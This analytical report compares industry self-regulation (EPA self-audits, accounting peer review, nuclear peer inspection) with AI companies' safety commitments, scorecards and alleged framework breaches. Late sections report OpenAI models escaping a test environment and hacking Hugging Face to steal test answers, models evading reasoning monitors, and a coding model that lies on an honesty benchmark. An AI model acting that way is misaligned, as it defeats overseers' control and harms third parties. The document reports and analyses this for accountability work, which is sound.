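Regulators can also try to get offenders to report their own violations. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancels or reduces civil penalties for violations that a company finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

The duty to correct the violation means that disclosure can be expensive even if the agency cancels the whole penalty. Let c be the cost of correction, f the full penalty and p the chance that a silent offender gets caught. Suppose a company that stays silent pays for the correction only if caught. With no penalty for reporting, it discloses only if

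c ≤ p × (f + c)

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught and the fine is $500,000, it will disclose a violation only if correcting it costs less than about $56,000. It will report a missing form but not a chimney that needs a $300,000 filter. A bigger discount for reporting can't change this, because companies that report already pay no penalty.

Companies' disclosures fit this pattern. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and the violations disclosed tended to involve reporting rather than excess emissions or permit breaches. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, suggest that companies don't disclose significant violations because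 the policy offers them a bad deal. They also point out that a self-audit is risky because it creates knowledge that a regulator or a disgruntled employee may later use against the company.

Studies disagree about whether inspections persuade companies to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) concluded that regulators have to put substantial resources into enforcement before companies will take part. A comparison of 551 companies with 551 others found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the self-reporting policy.

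The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. All 551 companies that had not used the policy had already been caught, often presumably by an inspector, so they had probably been inspected more often than the average company. Suppose inspectors visit 20% of all companies in a year, and a visit doubles the chance that a company discloses. About 33% of disclosers will then have had a visit, which is more than the 20% among all companies but less than the share among known offenders, which is perhaps 60%. Comparing disclosers with known offenders could therefore hide a real effect of inspections, or even make inspections appear to reduce disclosure.

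*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) also investigated whether disclosure leads to better conduct. In *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short reports that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better afterwards, but only under certain conditions, some of which regulators can influence. The companies chose whether to make this commitment, so it may not have caused all of the improvement. A recently inspected company has reason both to disclose and to behave better, and a company that discloses in an unusually bad year would probably do better the next year anyway.

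### When accounting firms judged one another

American accounting firms used to review one another's audit work under the profession's peer review programme, and the reviewing firm issued a clean, modified or adverse opinion. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that firms gained clients after receiving clean opinions and lost them after receiving modified or adverse ones.

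The loss of clients after adverse opinions is better evidence for peer review than its critics might have expected, since a poor review would not drive away a client that wanted a lenient auditor. But it shows only that clients learned something from the opinions, not that reviewers found most of the bad audits. If reviewers caught one poor firm in five and never criticised a good one, every adverse opinion would be correct, and four in five poor firms would still have clean opinions.

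The accounting scandals of the early 2000s ended peer review. In May 2002, *The Accounting Profession*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, still focused on proposals to strengthen self-regulation. Later that year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can fine them. Firms that audit more than 100 public companies are inspected every year, and the rest every three years.

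The board's main published measure is the share of inspected audits that it lists in Part I.A of its reports. It lists an audit there if the inspectors think the firm signed off the accounts without enough evidence. For the four largest firms together, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports a share of 8% for 2025, with Deloitte and EY at 5%, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%.

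The board picks many audits because they look risky, so these figures are not breach rates for all audits. Suppose a firm carries out 100 risky audits, of which 40% are deficient, and 900 routine ones, of which 5% are. Overall, 8.5% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 50 risky audits and 14 routine ones, they will find about 32% of them deficient. If they then switched to a random sample, that rate would drop to about 8.5% without any change in how the firm works.

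The samples are also small. PwC's 9% is six of 64 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 19%, so PwC's result can't be distinguished from KPMG's or Deloitte's. A deficient audit also does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

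The fall from 20% to 8% is too big to be chance if the other three firms had about as many inspections as PwC, but it has several possible causes. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a sceptical commentator calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17%. Another drop of six points, like the previous year's, would have led to 14%. The board published a staff study to explain the smaller improvement in 2024, but the commentator found no such study for 2025.

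The board had changed in the meantime. Accounting Today describes both the board and its inspection programme as "mostly reconstituted", and Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to its budget and about 5% to its staff. Jarvis's *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* (2026) reports that its fines also fell sharply that year. Weaker inspection would lower the recorded fault rate even if audits were no better. Inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they faulted 66% of audits of brokerage firms, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

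The inspection record of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) cannot show whether public inspection works better than peer review, because peer reviewers gave an opinion on a whole firm, while the board counts faults in individual audits. Across all the firms it inspects, the PCAOB found faults in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, but there are no comparable figures from before 2002.

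### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is probably the best case for leaving enforcement to an industry. American nuclear operators founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the institute has 27 members, and the industry oversees it but also gave it ample authority to press individual members for change. Every operator knew that an accident at one plant would affect all of them.

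The institute checks conduct directly. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant and compare what they see with standards that the industry helped to write. According to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, these evaluations are intrusive and comprehensive. The inspectors brief the operator's chief executive, and all the chief executives attend an annual conference.

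James Ellis, a former head of the institute, says the things that hold members to account include numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives reportedly see one another's. This may avoid a problem that King and Lenox saw in the chemical industry, where exposing one company could damage the reputation of all. Peers can criticise a nuclear operator without alarming people who live near other operators' plants. But outsiders can't check the institute's judgments against its grades.

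Devanney's opinion piece *Why is INPO far more effective than the NRC* credits INPO's effectiveness mostly to insurance. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes operators share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. If an accident cost $10 billion and 27 operators shared it equally, each would pay about $370 million. Cutting the yearly chance of an accident at someone else's plant by 0.1 percentage points would then save each of them an average of $370,000 a year. An operator with this much at stake would have reason to spend $300,000 on a complaint against another member, unlike the small company in the earlier example of a chemical association.

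Devanney adds that a plant outside the institute could hardly get insurance. If so, a nuclear operator is free to resign in theory, but it would risk having to stop generating power. The institute would therefore not have the weakness that Lenox saw in voluntary associations, whose members can escape a penalty by leaving.

He also thinks poorly of the NRC's own inspectors, and regards the institute's, many of them experienced plant operators, as much better at finding problems. Others see the regulator as essential. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis and the institute's chairman emeritus, Zack Pate, described their methods to the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, thought it might recommend a similar body for the oil industry. But according to Claims Journal (2010), he wanted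 it only in addition to strong federal regulation.

Comparing the institute with other industries suggests that neither peer pressure nor peer inspection is enough on its own. Chief executives in Responsible Care also met and put pressure on one another, but for most of the 1990s nobody from outside a company checked what it had done, and members' pollution did not fall faster than that of other companies. Accounting firms inspected one another but still lost the right to regulate themselves. They competed for clients and did not have to pay for one another's failures.

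Unlike the others, the nuclear industry had a direct financial stake in its worst member and a regulator that could close that member's plant. These two conditions look the most important, but the evidence for this is thin. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident that led them to found the institute also frightened managers and regulators, who might have made the plants safer without the institute. The shared insurance, the inspections and the regulator all covered the same plants, so comparing plants can't show which of the three mattered most.

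### Can detection, independence and penalties be told apart?

The regimes in this section changed several things at once, with one exception.

| Case | Detection | Independence of the checker | Penalty for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New audit rules in Gujarat | Increased | Increased | Unchanged |
| Extra inspections in Gujarat | Increased | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| EPA Audit Policy | Differed between companies | Unchanged | Reduced for those who disclosed |
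| Public inspection of accounting firms | Changed | Increased | Changed |
| Nuclear institute | Increased | Peers added to public inspectors | Increased through insurance and peer pressure |

The exception is a second experiment in Gujarat, which ran at the same time as the audit reform. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the state's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants twice as often, making the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

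Detection still matters. The regulator had already been aiming its inspections at the plants it suspected most. Half the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator punished severely. In the researchers' model, targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An association that advertises twice as many audits may therefore achieve little if the extra audits go to members without serious violations, or if members that fail face no consequences.

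The first experiment comes closest to showing the effect of independence, because the same audit firms reported more honestly when they no longer depended on the plant. But they also knew that backcheckers might repeat their readings, which may explain part of the improvement. Even an auditor who is independent of the client may skip visits to save money if nobody checks the work.

The evidence is weakest on how the size of penalties affects compliance. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced the harshest penalties and cut their pollution most, but they may also have had the cheapest reductions left to make. The NCAA changed its penalties and its betting rules within a few years of each other, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. None of these studies raised penalties for only some organisations while holding inspections and auditors constant.

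An experiment could separate the effects of changing the auditor's independence, the backchecks and the penalty, but it would have to be large. Testing every combination of these changes would require eight groups, or about 59 plants each in a study the size of the first Gujarat experiment. Comparing two groups that small would give roughly twice the margin of error of comparing two halves of the full sample. The measured fall in emissions was only just statistically significant, and it came from larger groups, even without the plants that received extra inspections. Researchers could recover some precision by pooling all the plants that shared a change, but the result would be an average over the other combinations. That average could hide the effect of a change that works only together with another, which is how Duflo and colleagues think parts of their package worked.

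## Scorecards of AI companies' voluntary commitments

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company tests or guards its models, so researchers who want to compare many companies usually have to score what the companies publish. If a developer promises to limit which employees can copy its models, and does so without telling anyone, it has kept its promise but disclosed nothing to score. A promise only to think about such limits would have been easy to keep, but it would have been a poor promise.

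Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, using 100 indicators on matters such as the data and computing power used to build a model. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates only the quality of companies' safety frameworks. It is much harder to measure whether companies have kept their promises.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

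The researchers turned the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the commitments' own wording. They gave each of the 16 companies one point or none on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. Their evidence came from the companies' blog posts, technical reports and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. If both had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "protecting children".

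The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3% (the published paper's abstract gives 54%). OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment can be calculated from the published scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
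|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research and reduce risks to society | 4 | 55% |
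| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% for labelling is misleading because eight companies whose main models produced no audio or images received full marks by default. The average for model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model, depends on a similar choice. It is 17% if Palantir is counted among the eleven companies that scored zero. But Palantir does not develop frontier models as far as the researchers knew, and their detailed scores give it all three points by default, which raises the average to 23%. Without the 35 default points for labelling and model weights, the overall average would fall from 53.3% to just under 50%.

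### How one indicator worked

To protect model weights, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services.

Only Anthropic earned the point on evidence, because its security standard indicated it had an insider risk programme. Palantir received the point by default. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider threat detection or related security services, but they scored zero because they did not clearly disclose using them to protect their own models. Meta scored zero because it had only announced an intention. OpenAI also scored zero, although Wang and colleagues cite an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees".

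One company in 16 had publicly described a programme to protect against insiders, but the number that ran one could be much higher. A company that sells such protection, for example, probably uses some itself, though it may not cover its AI models. Even Anthropic's point rests on its own account of its security, which the researchers did not check.

### Why silence counts as failure

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, that it kept the promise without telling anyone, or that the researchers missed the evidence. Adobe, for example, has 19 zeros. The researchers found nothing relevant for ten of them, and relevant evidence that fell short of their standard for the other nine.

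Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They still treated silence as failure because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This rule gives companies a reason to disclose more, but some silence is defensible, since details of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government.

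Recorded breach rates are usually too low, but treating every zero as a breach has the opposite effect, because it includes promises that companies kept without leaving public evidence. If no company earned a point for a promise it had not kept, then

average score = share of promises fulfilled × share of fulfilled promises with public evidence

The table shows what an average score of 53.3% would mean for different levels of disclosure.

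| Fulfilled promises with public evidence | Promises fulfilled | Promises not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 60% | 89% | 11% |
| 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

The true failure rate could therefore be from zero to 47%. It could also be higher, because some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies received a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

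A lack of published information is better evidence of a breach when the commitment is to report publicly. Companies missed 40 of the 112 available points on that commitment, or 36%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published evaluations of severe safety risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

Even the 36% is not a breach rate, because the commitments did not cover every model. For the first seven companies, they covered only models more powerful than any released by July 2023, and for the companies that signed in September, only models more powerful than the company's own best at the time. A company that had released no such model since signing was not bound to report anything, but it could still lose points for its existing flagship model.

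Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. She found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. Asking companies directly has a different weakness, which is that they can judge themselves generously. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

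Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Belonging to the forum earned a company two of the 30 points, which explains some of the gap, but at most a fifth. The forum's published guidance on safety practices may also help its six members, but they include some of the largest technology companies, which may simply publish more. The study scored only signatories, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

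### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the next summit is easier to check, because any company that had published nothing by then broke it.

By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, ten of the 16 original signatories were on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. At least 38% of the signatories therefore missed the deadline, unless one of the six published a framework in time and later removed it. The list doesn't show how many of the other ten were late.

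The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports later results for two of the six companies. In July 2026, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The Seoul signatories also promised to set risk thresholds and to stop work on any model they could not keep below those thresholds. METR's comparison of the frameworks shows how many had put the main parts of these promises in writing.

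| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Number of the original 16 |
|---|---|
| Any framework | 10 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 8 |
| A framework with conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere had conditions for neither. These omissions make it harder for outsiders to tell when a company should stop, though they don't prove that the companies would carry on with a dangerous model.

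The 38% figure is the closest any of these scorecards comes to a breach rate, because it covers every original signatory and a company that publishes nothing has broken its promise. However, this promise is the easiest to check, and a company can publish a framework on time and then ignore it.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The AI Safety Index covers much more than voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas.

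Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to produce a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
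| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned marks that silent companies could not get. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice. The institute left out how companies protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose this, whereas Wang and colleagues gave silent companies a zero.

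The grades cover whether companies kept their promises, how good those promises were, and how much the companies disclosed. They also cover matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as benchmark results, military work, and whether it had endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The experts judged the quality of safety frameworks, which is separate from whether companies follow them. A company that made no promises could therefore receive a failing grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks without having published any. The institute says these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

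Small changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added two indicators and a new expert since the previous edition. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, had just given a dire warning about AI at a UN conference. These views probably matter most for grades that depend heavily on judgment, such as the grades for existential risk preparation, where no company did better than D+. They matter much less for checking whether a company has published a framework.

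Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models. This is a reasonable objection to indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, so releasing them can't explain all of Mistral's low grades.

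The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause work unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of the revised pledges make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes are withdrawals of commitments, and the finding does not show that any of the four companies continued work that its policy at the time required it to stop.

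The four companies that had weakened their pledges also had the four highest grades. According to METR's list, they were the only companies in the index whose frameworks included conditions for halting development. DeepSeek had no framework to weaken, so counting only withdrawals would make it look more reliable than Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that all of these statements are conditional on several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. No company has promised to stop first, so none would break these newer commitments by continuing while its competitors also continued.

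## Reported breaches of AI companies' safety frameworks

Checking whether a company followed its framework when it built and released a particular model requires comparing the wording of the commitment with what the company did. A grade for the framework can't replace that comparison. Most comparisons of this kind for AI developers come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks changes to safety policies and alleged violations of them. As of mid-November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of its allegations, so readers have to weigh them against the companies' own documents.

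### OpenAI's first "High" cyber rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against them, for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model.

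OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. The main evidence for both sides is in OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring its own staff's use of the model. But the monitoring didn't check actions as they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

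In the same section, OpenAI said it had recently noticed an ambiguity in its framework. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning that a model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitment and thereby violating California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

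The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards. OpenAI feared that an autonomous model able to escape its test environment or its monitors could make every other risk harder to track. One can read that fear as the reason for the safeguards, and therefore as limiting them to autonomous models. But this reading is less likely because a separate table in the framework already requires a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. The cyber requirement would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

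Outside readers mostly side with the watchdog, the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2025 text, includes misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also saw none, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several of these cases.

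A breach means failing a commitment as it was worded at the time, so OpenAI's wording matters more than its intent, and that wording supports the critics' reading. If that reading is right, OpenAI came close to conceding the breach when it made its admission about its monitoring. There would be a breach only if staff also used the model on a "large scale". The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests wide use but doesn't prove it.

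OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it was. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the framework.

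### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased system. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports two allegations about OpenAI's safety framework.

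One question concerns the misalignment safeguards disputed in February. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models in the attack reportedly acted on their own for days, so they seem to have had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might answer that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment, but it could hardly argue again that its models lacked long-range autonomy.

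The other allegation is that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

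Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack, but he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to interpretation, because the flaws the models exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating but promised a technical report.

The rating matters because OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, the promise lets work resume once OpenAI has written the standards down, even if it hasn't yet met them. OpenAI later described a two-week pause in one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for release, which is less than a halt to all development. Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on when a model became Critical and when the standards had been specified, both of which OpenAI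 decides under the framework.

These events led to the first lawsuit by California's attorney general over OpenAI's control of its own models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he calls risky.

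OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI did not concede in either statement that it broke its framework.

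No court has tested the state's allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Even a ruling might not settle whether OpenAI breached its framework. The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and a judge could find OpenAI's assurances misleading without deciding what "Critical" means in the framework.

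Other authorities have also acted, but none has reached a finding. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, according to Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, which cites Reuters.

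### Missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The framework defines three tiers of increasing risk for every category except manipulation.

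The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit the law, much as it had said when it published that document.

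OpenAI promised to estimate risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also said it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the risk remaining after safeguards. So if it followed its policy, it should have considered the tiers before each release. The chapter on risk assessment contains nothing about publishing the result, so a duty to publish would have to come from the separate chapter on model reporting or from the law.

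For cyberattacks, mostly just the label is missing. Tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as Critical in the older framework, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so anyone who compares the two documents can work out Astra's tier.

Loss of control is different because the older framework has no rating for it, as the Midas Project points out. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers instructed them to. The description of tier 2 includes that ability, but a tier 2 model must evade detection reliably across a variety of tests. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These findings don't show which tier Astra belongs in, or whether OpenAI ever assigned one.

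If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, the only possible breach is failing to disclose them. It would be more serious if OpenAI never considered the tiers, because it may then have skipped part of the assessment it had promised to base its releases on.

### Google's update to Deep Think

Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

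Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had also run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

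The timing makes that plausible, but the scores don't prove it. A model can solve more puzzles when it has more time to work on them, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a better comparison. Google's first answer doesn't fully address the complaint, because the quoted commitment depends on how much performance improves, and an update can improve performance a great deal without a new underlying model.

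Google's second answer is a better defence, because the quoted words require it to evaluate the update but not to publish the results. If Google ran adequate evaluations before the launch, it kept this promise, although it may have fallen short of the Seoul commitment to transparency. Outsiders have only Google's statement that it ran them, which it did not make until the watchdog asked a second time.

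### xAI's deadline and its honesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among the signatories that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the French summit of February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months late. If a draft full of placeholders counts as a framework, xAI met the deadline. If it doesn't, xAI broke the promise as worded, though it did eventually publish. Of all the cases here, this one needs the least inside knowledge to judge, since anyone can compare the draft with what the signatories had promised to include.

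The August version contained an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models knowingly make false statements. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That would be a good defence if the framework limited the rule to general-purpose models, but Gallagher mentions no such restriction. She also argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own instead of just answering questions. That argument concerns where the rule should apply, but whether xAI broke the rule depends on whether it had an exception when the model was released. Unless it did, this is the clearest breach among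 the disputed cases, because xAI chose both the test and the threshold, and the model's score was far outside it.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a dishonesty rate of 49% would fall just below the threshold, as she says it did. Such a result gives little assurance that the model is on the right side of the line. If the benchmark had 1,000 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 52%. xAI would still have kept its promise, because the rule as Gallagher describes it depends on the measured score.

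### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that requirement. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic now describes its safety plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, and that it will grade its own progress on them.

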